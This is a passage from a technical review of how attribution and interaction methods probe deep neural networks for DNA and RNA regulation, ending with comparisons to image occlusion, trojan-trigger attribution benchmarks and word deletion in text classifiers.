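For each of the 244 experiments, the researchers placed the protein's best six-letter word in the middle of the synthetic RNAs and added GCGCGC at one end or the other. They also tested GCGCGC without the six-letter word as a control. Adding GCGCGC at the 3′ end had a systematic effect in nearly all the experiments, although the size of the effect varied between proteins. The finding held with other backgrounds.

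These proteins recognise different motifs, so a bias in the laboratory procedure is more likely than nearly all of them sharing a preference for G and C at one end of a test RNA. Koo and colleagues say that they do not know where the effect comes from, and that many steps of the procedure could have produced it. Global importance analysis showed that GCGCGC raises the prediction, and by how much, but it could not determine whether the protein or the experiment was responsible.

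These results also help explain why ResidualBind was so accurate. Its average correlation with the measurements was 0.690, compared with 0.460 for the best older short-word method. The motifs on its maps closely resembled those found by earlier methods, so they don't explain the difference. Koo and colleagues believe the improvement comes from the position and spacing of features, including the bias. If so, part of the improvement reflects how well the model predicts this kind of experiment. Koo and colleagues suggest this may be why neural networks have a smaller advantage over short-word methods on data from living cells.

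### Motif spacing in BPNet

The same experiments can measure how one motif affects binding at another. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained BPNet on 1,000-letter stretches of mouse DNA to predict, letter by letter, the signal from a laboratory method that locates bound proteins very precisely. The data covered Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, four proteins that help keep embryonic stem cells unspecialised. The researchers used TF-MoDISco to find candidate motifs, so they did not have to guess them.

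One study inserted a motif A into random sequences and measured the height *h*A of the average predicted peak for the protein that binds it. It then added a motif B at a distance *d* and measured the peak at A again, *h*AB, after subtracting signal that spilled over from B. The effect of B on binding at A is the ratio *h*AB / *h*A. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 2 means B doubles the predicted binding. Repeating this for many distances gives a curve, and swapping the roles of A and B gives the effect in the other direction.

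The effect often differed between the two directions. A nearby Sox2 motif increased the predicted binding of Nanog, most strongly within 35 letters, but a Nanog motif did not increase the predicted binding of Sox2. A combined motif for Oct4 and Sox2 increased the predicted binding of other proteins up to about 150 letters away, while the motifs of those proteins had little effect on the binding of Oct4 and Sox2. Cells wrap stretches of DNA about that long around proteins to form nucleosomes, so the result fits the view that Oct4 and Sox2 open up packed DNA for other proteins.

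In the insertion experiment, how much two Nanog motifs strengthened each other rose and fell with the distance between them, peaking about every 10.5 letters. That is the length of one turn of the DNA helix, so motifs at the peak distances lie on the same side of the molecule. BPNet's attribution scores had already shown the same period around Nanog motifs in natural sequences, but those sequences differ in many ways besides spacing. The insertion experiment varied only the distance between the motifs and placed them in random sequences.

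Counting how often motifs occur at each distance in the genome would have been misleading, because a spacing can be common without affecting binding. Avsec and colleagues found that 83% of the most frequent distances came from remnants of ancient viruses, which had copied themselves around the genome with their motifs in fixed positions.

The researchers also ran the removal experiment. They took pairs of motifs in real mouse sequences, replaced one with random letters, and measured the predicted binding at the other. The effects depended on distance and direction much as before but were smaller. Avsec and colleagues think the main reason is that natural motifs are often weaker than the ideal versions they had inserted. Other motifs in the real sequences may also have buffered the loss. Inserting the weaker natural versions into random sequences could separate these explanations. If their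 effects were still large, buffering would be the more likely cause.

Finally, they tested the network's predictions in living cells. They used the genome-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters of either a Sox2 motif or a nearby Nanog motif, and measured binding in three separately derived cell lines for each change. Damaging the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 from it and reduced Nanog binding across the region. Damaging the Nanog motif reduced Nanog binding there and nearby but left Sox2 binding almost unchanged. BPNet had predicted both results. This is good evidence that the one-way effect is real at this site, though they tested only one region, chosen because it had both motifs and periodic Nanog binding.

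*InfluenceNet*, a network with a different architecture, later recovered both the 10.5-letter rhythm and the effect of the Oct4–Sox2 motif, so these results are less likely to come from a quirk of BPNet's design. They could still reflect an error common to the measurements, because both networks were trained on data from the same laboratory method.

### Larger regions in CREME

Genes can depend on stretches of DNA many thousands of letters away, and testing motifs one by one over such distances is unwieldy. In *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics*, Toneyan and Koo (2023) therefore removed and inserted blocks of 5,000 letters, called tiles. Their program, CREME, works with networks such as Enformer, and they used it to study Enformer's predictions of gene activity in a human leukaemia cell line.

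They first kept the 5,000 letters around the start of each gene and shuffled everything else, averaging over ten dinucleotide shuffles. Predicted activity fell for most of the 4,527 genes. They then selected 152 genes whose surroundings strongly raised activity, 11 whose surroundings lowered it, and 40 whose surroundings made little difference.

For each of these genes, they tested 39 tiles. They shuffled one tile at a time to see whether it was necessary. To see whether it was sufficient, they put the tile and the start of the gene at their original positions in an otherwise shuffled sequence. The two tests often gave different results. In surroundings that raised activity, individual tiles usually had little effect on their own, which suggests that most of these genes need several tiles. In surroundings that were neutral or lowered activity, tiles had larger effects on their own than in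 the original sequence. Toneyan and Koo attribute this to competition between regulatory elements.

To study joint effects, they shuffled the tile whose loss lowered activity most, left it shuffled, and repeated the search among the remaining tiles. On average, five tiles accounted for more than 80% of a gene's predicted activity. They then compared the joint loss with the sum of the losses from shuffling each tile alone. The effects were roughly additive when averaged over the 152 genes, but varied widely between genes. They were additive for 65 genes. For 59, tiles could substitute for one another, so shuffling them one at a time understated their importance. For the other 28, tiles depended on one another, so the single-tile losses added up to more than the joint loss. Masking can therefore hide whole regions when they are removed one at a time, just as it hides letters on a mutagenesis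 map.

Replacement text is a bigger problem at this scale. A random stretch of 5,000 letters contains any given six-letter word about 1.2 times on each strand, so shuffling a tile always creates new motifs as well as destroying old ones. Averaging over shuffles evens out chance differences between them but does not eliminate the new motifs, so the measured effect is the difference between the real tile and typical shuffled DNA. The sufficiency test also replaces about 95% of the input, which makes the input much less like the network's training data than shuffling one tile does. Toneyan and Koo acknowledge that predictions for such sequences may be less reliable.

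Enformer may also model the biology incorrectly. Most of the activating tiles CREME found were close to the start of the gene, and their number fell with distance. This may be true of real genes, but *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* concludes that networks of this kind make little use of distant enhancers. So a tile with no effect in CREME could contain an enhancer that matters in the cell but that Enformer never learned to use.

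### Toolkits

Researchers no longer need to write these experiments from scratch. *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (Toneyan and Koo, 2024), the journal version of the CREME work, adds a way to narrow an important region down to the smaller elements within it. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) describes a more general package that provides experiments to run on a network that the user has chosen and trained. In Tangermeme, the insertion experiment is called marginalization and the removal experiment is called ablation.

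In a demonstration, Schreiber generated 100 random DNA sequences of 2,114 letters with roughly the genome's letter frequencies. He placed ATGATGTCAT in the middle of each and compared a network's predictions of DNA accessibility before and after the insertion. For the ablation, he started from the sequences with the motif and shuffled a window of about 45 letters around it. Because the motif's surroundings were already random, the ablation mainly reverses the insertion and does not test whether the motif is necessary in any natural sequence. In natural DNA, a window that wide could also destroy a neighbouring motif, so the user would have to choose it more carefully.

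Besides comparing predictions, users of the package can insert a motif into many backgrounds and calculate an attribution map for each background with and without the motif. Averaging the maps shows which letters of the motif matter across backgrounds rather than in one particular sequence. Users can also test every motif in a database by inserting each one.

Tangermeme can also search for patterns that nobody has proposed. The user specifies a desired change in the prediction, and the program designs short sequences that produce it on average across many backgrounds, without trying every possible sequence. The resulting sequences change the network's output effectively, but they may not occur in any genome. To learn whether the network relies on such a pattern in practice, one would still have to look for it in real sequences and remove it there.

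## How can interactions between positions or motifs be measured?

To measure an interaction, researchers compare the effect of making two changes together with the effects of making each change separately. In the BPNet spacing experiments, they did this for motifs they had already chosen. Other methods search a sequence for interacting letters or motifs without choosing them in advance. The number of possible combinations is very large, and different methods sometimes give different sizes, or even opposite signs, for the interaction between the same two sites.

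### Changing two letters at a time

Second-order mutagenesis makes every mutant that differs from the original sequence in two letters. Comparing their predictions with those for the single mutants gives the interaction *I*ᵢⱼ for each choice of replacement letters. A sequence of *L* letters has *L*(*L* − 1)/2 pairs of positions, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of replacements, so the number of double mutants is

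9 × *L*(*L* − 1)/2

For 200 letters this is 179,100, compared with 600 single mutants. Each higher order triples the number of replacement combinations per group and also has more groups of positions to cover:

| Letters changed together | Mutants of a 200-letter sequence | Predictions needed for one effect or interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2 |
| 2 | 179,100 | 4 |
| 3 | 35 million | 8 |
| 6 | 60 trillion | 64 |

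The last column matters because a network's predictions can vary slightly between similar sequences for no biological reason. If each prediction has an independent error of the same size, a pairwise interaction has twice the error of a single prediction, and a six-way interaction has eight times the error of a single prediction.

Measuring only pairwise interactions saves computation but can miss a six-letter pattern. In the earlier motif with a threshold, every pair of letters had an interaction of zero, although the six single-letter effects did not add up to the effect of the whole motif. Pairwise measurements can also miss a partial motif. If a model responds only to a complete UGCAUG, changing two letters cannot trigger a response at a site with three wrong letters.

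Searching a whole sequence for interactions requires a shortcut, but far fewer tests are needed if the motif's location is already known. A six-letter motif has 135 double mutants, and testing all 4,096 six-letter words at that location covers interactions of every order within the motif.

### Recomputing the map after a mutation

Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), a method by Greenside and colleagues, measures how mutating one letter (the source) changes the attribution score of every other letter (the targets). One backward pass scores every letter, so the method can measure these changes all at once by comparing the attribution maps from before and after the mutation. Each target's interaction score is its original score minus its new one. If a target's score changes, its importance depended on the source.

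The reasoning is exact if the attribution score is the drop in output from removing the target. That drop is *D*ⱼ in the original sequence and *D*ⱼ − *I*ᵢⱼ after the source is removed, so the difference is *I*ᵢⱼ. DFIM instead uses a fast attribution method, such as DeepLIFT or gradient × input. Scoring all pairs in a 200-letter sequence then requires 601 maps, one for the original and one for each of the 600 single mutants.

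The price is that the size of the interaction now depends on the attribution method. Take two copies of UGCAUG that contribute 2 each to an output capped at 3, and let the first copy be the source. The second copy's total scores are as follows:

| Attribution method | Before removing the first copy | After removing it | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from removing the second copy | 1 | 2 | −1 |
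| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 6 | −6 |

All three detect the buffering and give it the right sign, but only the first gives its size. Gradient × input repeats the error of adding up the letters of a motif. Greenside and colleagues warn that the weaknesses of an attribution method carry over to DFIM, and they recommend using several methods. The scores can also differ when source and target swap roles, whereas *I*ᵢⱼ is the same in both directions. This difference may come from the approximation and doesn't necessarily mean that one protein depends on the other.

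A whole source motif can be mutated in one step by replacing its letters with average letter frequencies. With a G and C content of 46%, each position in the motif becomes 0.27 A, 0.23 C, 0.23 G and 0.27 T. This avoids accidentally creating a new site, but no real sequence has a mixture of letters at a single position.

Their main test used the 60,000 simulated sequences in which only those with both ELF1 and SIX5 motifs were positive. They also scattered AP1 and TAL1 motifs over all the classes as decoys. Among the positive sequences, only pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 had strong interaction scores. To judge significance, the researchers shuffled the sequences, recalculated the scores and fitted a normal distribution to the new scores. Most of the true pairs passed this test after correction for multiple testing, and no type of decoy pair did. The network could have solved the task by adding the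 evidence for the two motifs before the final sigmoid, but the scores would then have been near zero. The strong scores therefore suggest that it had learned to combine the motifs in another way.

Greenside and colleagues then trained a network on 1,000-letter sequences from a human blood cell line to predict the binding of GATA1, GATA2 and TAL1. They used GATA1 motifs as sources and TAL1 motifs as targets, and grouped the pairs by distance:

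| Distance in letters | Number of motif pairs |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 13,004 |
| 20 to 50 | 18,898 |
| 50 to 100 | 28,684 |
| 100 to 200 | 211,154 |

Pairs less than 20 letters apart had significantly higher scores than each of the other groups (*P* < 10⁻¹⁶). With this many pairs, even a small difference would be significant, so the *P* value doesn't show that the difference is large. Some pairs about 70 letters apart also interacted strongly. This fits an independent analysis of genetic variants in related cells, which found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding up to 75 letters away.

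DFIM can also find interactions between single letters. The yeast protein Cbf1 binds CACGTG, and a laboratory had measured its binding to more than a million sequences with this core and five varying letters on each side. In a network trained on these data, Greenside and colleagues found a strong interaction between a T just before the core and an A just after it. The laboratory had found the same pair by fitting the network's predictions with a linear model that included terms for pairs of letters. The interactions were clear in the 5,000 sequences that Cbf1 bound most strongly and uniformly weak in the 5,000 it bound least.

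### Second derivatives

A second derivative measures how the slope for one input changes as another input changes, so it is a natural measure of interaction for a smooth function. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives. But a network with ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its slopes are constant within each piece and jump at the boundaries. Its Hessian is therefore zero at any input that isn't on a boundary, even when the inputs interact strongly.

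Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(*t*) = (1/*k*) log(1 + e^(*kt*))

Increasing *k* brings the curve closer to the ReLU. At *k* = 10 the two differ by at most 0.07, but the curve has a smooth bend with a non-zero second derivative in place of the ReLU's sharp corner. The network doesn't need retraining.

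A smooth network can still be flat at the input under study. Integrated Hessians therefore look along the whole path from a reference *x′* to the input *x*. The integrated gradient of input *i* is itself a function of all the inputs, so Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients a second time, to ask how much input *j* contributes to the score of input *i*. For two different inputs this gives

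Γᵢⱼ = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)(*xⱼ* − *x′ⱼ*) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²*f*(*x′* + αβ(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ*∂*xⱼ* dα dβ

An XOR network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. With both inputs off as the reference, integrated gradients gives the same scores whether both inputs are off or both are on, because the output is 0 in either case. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both are on, because each input alone would raise the output but together they cancel.

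All the Γ values, including each input's term with itself, add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*). An input's term with itself, Γᵢᵢ, is meant to be its main effect, which is what remains of its integrated gradient after subtracting its interactions. But Γᵢᵢ can be nonzero even when the input has no effect on its own. If *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1, neither input changes the output without the other, yet Γ₁₂ = Γ₂₁ = ¼ and the remaining half of the output goes to the two main effects. Γ can also give different scores to interactions of the same size. The saturated network from earlier, whose output is the sum of two inputs capped at 1, has an interaction of −1, equal in size to the product's, but its Γ₁₂ approaches −0.17 as SoftPlus approaches the ReLU. The size of the score depends on where along the path the function bends.

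Janizek and colleagues tested integrated Hessians against other methods on data with ten inputs, where the target was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast the error grew. They write that integrated Hessians did best for all five kinds of interaction they tried, though in the caption to their main result they make an exception for an estimate of the Shapley interaction index.

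### Averaging over every context

The Shapley interaction index, which Janizek and colleagues credit to Grabisch and Roubens, applies the idea of Shapley values to pairs. It measures the interaction of two inputs while every possible subset of the other inputs is present, and averages the results:

Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*M* − 1)!] × [*f*(*S*, *i*, *j*) − *f*(*S*, *i*) − *f*(*S*, *j*) + *f*(*S*)]

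Here *M* is the number of inputs, and *S* runs over all subsets that leave out *i* and *j*. Second-order mutagenesis uses just one of these contexts, the one in which all the other letters are intact.

An interaction missed in that context can appear in others. The motif with a threshold outputs max(0, *m* − 4) for *m* matching letters. Take any pair of its letters and suppose that three of the other four match. Adding either letter of the pair leaves the output at 0, but adding both makes five matches and raises it to 1, so the interaction is 1. If any other number of those four letters match, the interaction is 0. The index gives each of the five possible numbers of matches, 0 to 4, a weight of one fifth, so every pair of letters scores 0.2.

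This takes many predictions, because each pair of letters in a 41-letter RNA has 2³⁹ contexts, about 550 billion. Sampling reduces the number, but Janizek and colleagues calculated that even with 200 samples per estimate, scoring all pairs of 500 inputs in 1,000 examples would take about 1,000 hours. In one-hot DNA, 500 inputs cover only 125 letters. Integrated Hessians scaled much better, although they were slower than the other methods when there were few inputs.

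### Fitting a simpler model to many mutants

Instead of measuring interactions one at a time, one can make many random mutants of a sequence and fit a formula to the network's predictions for all of them. SQUID, a program described by Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, does this with 100,000 mutants in which each letter has a 10% chance of changing. It first calculates a hidden score

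φ = θ₀ + Σ θ(*i*, *b*) *x*(*i*, *b*) + Σ θ(*i*, *b*; *j*, *c*) *x*(*i*, *b*) *x*(*j*, *c*)

where *x*(*i*, *b*) is 1 if position *i* has the letter *b*, and the last sum runs over pairs of different positions. The additive version leaves out this last sum. A fitted curve *g* then converts φ into a prediction, which lets the formula describe floors and ceilings. SQUID also fits how far the network's predictions scatter around the curve.

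A given pair of replacements appears in about one in 900 mutants, or about 111 times in the library, but a given set of three appears only about four times. The library therefore provides good evidence about pairs but little about specific triples. Each pair of positions needs 16 parameters, one for each combination of letters. A 100-letter sequence needs 79,200 of these parameters, almost as many as there are mutants, and Seitz and colleagues ran into computational difficulties beyond about that length.

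The curve improved the fit when additive models were fitted to ResidualBind-32, a network that predicts DNA accessibility, at sites for the protein AP-1. Almost any two mutations in the seven-letter core TGAGTCA lowered the prediction nearly to its background level, so further mutations changed little. For one representative sequence, the additive model explained 58% of the variance in the network's predictions without the curve and 86% with it.

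In one test, Seitz and colleagues compared maps of the same motif at 50 places in the genome. SQUID's maps varied less from place to place than maps from mutagenesis, saliency or the linear method LIME. Consistency alone is weak evidence, since a method that drew the same motif every time would get a perfect score. Their second test compared the scores with laboratory measurements of single-letter changes in 15 regulatory sequences. The table gives the average correlation for three networks:

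| Network | Saliency | Mutagenesis | SQUID with a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

SQUID improves on mutagenesis slightly in all three. Mutagenesis gives the network's exact prediction for each change, including any error in it. SQUID averages over many mutants, which smooths out some of these errors, so it matches the laboratory result better here but describes the network less exactly.

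To measure interactions, the researchers applied the pairwise version to 50 genomic sequences, each with two AP-1 sites between 4 and 20 letters apart. Interactions were strongly positive between important letters of the same site and strongly negative between the two sites. These are the double counting and buffering from the earlier invented models, occurring together in a trained network.

### Clustering the maps of mutants

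*Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, preprint, October 2025) describes SEAM, which starts from the same kind of library but calculates an attribution map for every mutant. It then groups mutants with similar maps into clusters and averages the maps within each cluster. A cluster might contain all the mutants that have lost a particular motif, or all those that have gained a new one.

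To find the mutations responsible, they use entropy to measure how much each position varies within a cluster. Entropy is 0 bits if all the sequences have the same letter at that position, and about 0.63 bits for an unselected position in a library with 10% mutation. Positions with entropy near 0 must keep their letter for the sequence to belong to the cluster. Entropy well above 0.63 bits means that mutation is unusually common at that position, as happens in a cluster of sequences that have lost a motif.

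Their clearest example of an interaction comes from the start of the human gene PIK3R3, in a network called CLIPNET that predicts where cells begin to copy DNA into RNA. One cluster had two mutations in common. Each alone hardly changed the map and only modestly changed the prediction. Together they created a CAAT box, a motif common near the starts of genes. This raised the predicted activity, reversed the direction of copying, and activated an initiator motif that was already in the original sequence but had no apparent function there. First-order mutagenesis of the original sequence would have missed these joint effects because it tests each mutation alone.

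SEAM can also estimate the interaction between two whole motifs. It puts the median predictions of four clusters into the formula for *I*ᵢⱼ: one with both motifs intact, one with neither, and one with each motif alone. These clusters should differ only in the two motifs. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM inherits the additive assumption of the maps it clusters and can overlook higher-order dependencies. For example, if two motifs fully buffer each other, they become visible only in mutants that have lost one of them.

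### Interactions that depend on the description

The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale of the output. One sequence in the SQUID study had three AP-1 sites. A pairwise formula fitted without a curve gave every pair of sites a positive interaction of similar size. With a curve, some interactions were positive and others negative. Disrupting one site lowered the prediction a lot, and disrupting a second lowered it much less. The formula without a curve could account for this smaller second drop only through its interaction terms, so it assigned similar ones to every pair.

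Interactions on the hidden scale are not necessarily the true ones. Suppose an output is 3 when two letters are both present and 0 otherwise. We can define φ as the number of letters present and let *g* be a curve that stays at 0 up to φ = 1 and reaches 3 at φ = 2. The letters are then additive in φ, and *g* produces the interaction in the output. Predicting what a double mutation does to the output still requires the interaction on the output scale, but φ may be more informative about whether two particular sites affect each other in a way that other pairs don't.

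There is a second ambiguity even on a fixed scale. The parameters of a pairwise formula are not unique, because the four one-hot entries at each position always add up to 1. One can add a constant to a letter's own parameter, subtract it from all that letter's pair parameters with one other position, and leave every prediction unchanged. The choice among such equivalent sets of parameters is a gauge, a term from physics. Here are three ways to write the same model, whose output is 3 if a U and a G are both present and 0 otherwise:

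| Starting point | Constant | Own effect of each letter | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither letter present | 0 | 0 for gaining it | 3 for gaining both |
| Both letters present | 3 | −3 for losing it | 3 for losing both |
| Average of the four cases | 0.75 | 0.75 if present, −0.75 if absent | 0.75 if both or neither are present, −0.75 otherwise |

In the first row the model looks like a pure interaction, while in the other two each letter also has its own effect. Gauge fixing means choosing one convention and converting all the parameters to it before interpreting them. SQUID's interaction analyses use what Seitz and colleagues call the empirical gauge, which averages over the mutant library. At each position, 90% of the sequences in that library keep the original letter, so the result is close to the second row.

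The interaction calculated from the four predictions, 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3, is the same in every gauge. When comparing two fitted models, it is therefore safer to compare interactions calculated from predictions than raw parameters. Nagai and colleagues recommend gauge fixing for separating additive effects from interactions, but gauge fixing cannot determine which output scale to use.

### Testing for false discoveries

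Searching many pairs will turn up large scores by chance. Five hundred motifs form 124,750 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would report more than 6,000 interactions even if there were none. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DIAMOND, a method that aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are false.

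DIAMOND gives every input a dummy partner called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same statistical relations among themselves as the real inputs, but they carry no extra information about the answer. DIAMOND trains a model on both sets and scores every pair of inputs. Any pair that includes a knockoff is false by design, so the number of such pairs above a threshold helps estimate how many pairs of real inputs above it are also false.

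The estimate works only if pairs of real inputs that don't interact score like pairs that include a knockoff. Existing interaction scores don't meet this condition, because two real inputs that each matter separately can get a high score without interacting, while a knockoff has no effect of its own to raise a pair's score. DIAMOND therefore first removes the separate effects, and any bias towards particular inputs, from each pair's score.

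Chen and colleagues tested DIAMOND on ten artificial functions with 20,000 examples each. Each function had 30 inputs, only ten of which affected the output, and the target false discovery rate was 20%. Adding the knockoffs gives 60 inputs and 1,770 pairs, of which 435 are pairs of real inputs. DIAMOND kept the false discovery rate under control for every type of model they tried, though it missed more of the true interactions with convolutional networks, which suit ordered data better than these tables. Without the step that removes separate effects, DIAMOND failed to control the rate, as did three simpler procedures, two of them based on shuffling.

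DIAMOND also controlled the false discovery rate when the researchers made deliberately bad knockoffs by shuffling each input separately. This is a mild test, because they seem to have drawn the inputs independently, and shuffled copies of independent inputs are close to valid knockoffs. Letters and motifs in a genome are correlated, which makes good knockoffs harder to construct. DIAMOND also trains a new model with twice as many inputs, so it cannot directly test interactions in an already trained network such as Enformer.

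*BaGGLS* uses regression to predict a yes-or-no label from the attribution scores of motifs and the products of pairs of scores. It assumes that most motifs are irrelevant and jointly shrinks the coefficients of all terms that involve the same motif. In 500 simulated datasets with ten features, the average error of its estimates was 0.70, compared with 0.81 for a standard method that took more than 100 times as long. *BaGGLS* ranks interactions by the size of their coefficients, which doesn't limit the proportion of false ones.

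### Attention weights

Some networks contain a self-attention layer, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from all positions. The weights for one position add up to 1, and the network computes them during an ordinary prediction, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. A large weight between two motifs doesn't by itself show that they interact, because the weight only multiplies the information at the other position. If that information is zero, or later layers don't use it, even a weight of 0.9 has no effect on the output.

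*A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (Jabeen and Ben-Hur, 2026) tested SATORI, an attention method from Ben-Hur's group. SATORI matches the filters of the first convolutional layer to known motifs and looks for pairs of filters with higher attention weights in positive sequences than in a background set. Each test dataset had 60,000 artificial sequences of 300 letters and used 40, 60 or 80 interacting pairs of motifs. Each positive sequence contained three of these pairs, with the two motifs of a pair 8 to 15 letters apart. Negative sequences contained one to three single motifs at least 40 letters apart.

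On data with 60 true pairs drawn from 25 motifs, SATORI's basic network found the pairs with an F1 score of 0.33, which rose to 0.36 with an added recurrent layer. Listing all 300 possible pairs of the motifs would also score 0.33, although that requires knowing the motifs, which SATORI had to find first. The recurrent layer improved classification much more, raising the AUC from 0.88 to 0.96. Adding further convolutional layers also improved classification but slightly worsened the detection of interactions.

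Jabeen and Ben-Hur added a training penalty for attention spread over many positions, which reduced false positives and usually also found more of the true pairs. With the penalty, SATORI was more accurate than DFIM, and in the deeper network it was more than 100 times faster. Weighting the attention scores by their effect on the output, using a form of integrated gradients, gave similar results to the raw scores.

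The data weaken the comparison with DFIM. Every positive sequence contained six motifs and every negative one at most three, so a network could tell them apart by counting motifs, without learning which ones form pairs. In that case, DFIM would be right to report no interaction between a planted pair. The attention maps had vertical stripes at the motifs because positions all over the sequence gave them high weights. These stripes show that the network uses a motif, but not that it combines it with a particular partner.

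On real data from human promoters, the penalty lowered the basic network's AUC from 0.82 to 0.79 and increased the number of interactions that SATORI reported. Nobody knows how many of these interactions are real, so the larger number is not evidence of better detection. Jabeen and Ben-Hur looked for the reported pairs in a database of proteins known to bind each other and found some matches, though proteins can cooperate on DNA without touching. To check whether the network uses the interaction between a pair of motifs identified from attention, one can replace the two motifs separately and together.

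## Do the same limits appear in image and language models?

The formula for the interaction between two letters applies to any two inputs of any model, so scores for single pixels or words leave out interactions just as scores for single letters do. Images also have a more basic problem, because one pixel on its own hardly affects a prediction. Text is more like DNA, since it is a sequence of separate units and changing one of them can reverse the output.

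### From one pixel to a patch

A typical image classifier takes 224 × 224 pixels, and an object may cover thousands of them. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so changing one pixel of a dog removes almost no information about the dog. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose first-layer filters cover 7 × 7 pixels in three colour channels. One pixel supplies 3 of a filter's 147 inputs, so changing it usually has little effect even on the first layer.

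They therefore covered part of the image with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square at other positions. This method, called occlusion, measures a removal effect for each patch. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". When the square covered the face but not the ball, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the last convolutional layer was to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

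The size of the square determines what occlusion can find. Suppose an object fills a 60 by 60 area, and the network's output is 1 as long as at least half of the object is visible, then falls in proportion to what remains. A square placed fully on the object has these effects:

| Side of the square in pixels | Share of the object hidden | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0 |
| 30 | 25% | 0 |
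| 45 | 56% | 0.125 |
| 60 | 100% | 1 |

When a small square covers one part of the object, the other parts still support the prediction, so it barely changes wherever the square is placed. A much larger square would change the prediction but would also cover the object's surroundings, and the map would not show whether the object or its surroundings mattered. Trying several sizes is practical, since moving a 60-pixel square across the image in steps of ten pixels takes only 289 predictions.

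There is also no obvious replacement for the patch. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) mentions blacking out a superpixel, a region of similar pixels, as an alternative to the grey square. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes filling the patch with random pixel values. Each replacement adds new features, such as the sharp edges of a grey square, and the network may respond to those as well as to the object's absence.

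### Locating planted triggers

Researchers can plant a pattern in an image classifier, as they do in simulated DNA, and check whether attribution maps locate it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* with trojans, hidden faults that make a network give a wrong label whenever a trigger is present. They retrained a standard network, ResNet50, on data in which a few images had a sticker and a false label. A smiley-face sticker, for example, was meant to make the network label any image a bullfrog. Each sticker fooled the network on at least 85% of the images it was meant to affect, so the network almost certainly used the stickers.

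The researchers then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with stickers. They measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between each method's map, with scores from −1 to 1, and a true map that was 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but most almost never beat a blank map, which scores every pixel 0. Occlusion was the only method that often did.

Casper and colleagues caution that a map can be further from the truth than a blank map and still be informative. The stickers measured 64 by 64 pixels, so a blank map's total distance from the truth is 4,096. Suppose a map gives every sticker pixel a score of 0.5 and every other pixel 0.05. The sticker would stand out clearly, but the distance is 4,096 × 0.5 + 46,080 × 0.05 = 4,352, which is worse than blank. It is also easy to do better than the blank map, because scoring a single sticker pixel 1 and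 everything else 0 reduces the distance to 4,095.

In a later version of the paper, Casper and colleagues replaced the distance with a correlation, which does not have this fault (the invented map above would get a perfect 1), and added a second network, VGG19. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, though gradient saliency, LIME and a few others did modestly better than it on average. The poor results of most methods therefore do not depend on the blank map.

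The test suits occlusion because a square cover is good for finding a square sticker. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has difficulty with very small features, large ones and sets of features. The true map may also be incomplete for some trojans. Two of the four stickers worked only on one class of image. One of these, a green star, made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The network needs both the star and the wallet to do this, yet any score on the wallet would count as an error against the true map.

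Gradient methods did much better in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which used other kinds of trigger and judged maps by changes in the network's output. In its tests, gradient-based and path-integration methods were the best and most stable at lowering the output for the planted label and restoring the correct one. As with DNA, how the methods rank depends on the pattern and the measure.

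### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest attribution method for text deletes each word in turn, or replaces it with a mask symbol, and records the change in output. Like mutagenesis, it misses redundant features. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains at least one word of strong praise and 0 otherwise. In the review "The acting was superb and the story was brilliant", removing either "superb" or "brilliant" leaves the output at 1 because the other word remains. Both words therefore score zero, even though removing both would change the output to 0.

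The opposite error occurs when two words reverse each other's effect. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the model's output from positive to negative, and methods that score words separately credit both "never" and "fails" with the positive sentiment. A reader could conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise. The next table gives invented outputs for both sentences, with 1 for positive and −1 for negative in the second.

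| Words left in the sentence | "superb" and "brilliant" | "never" and "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | −1 |
| Only the second | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

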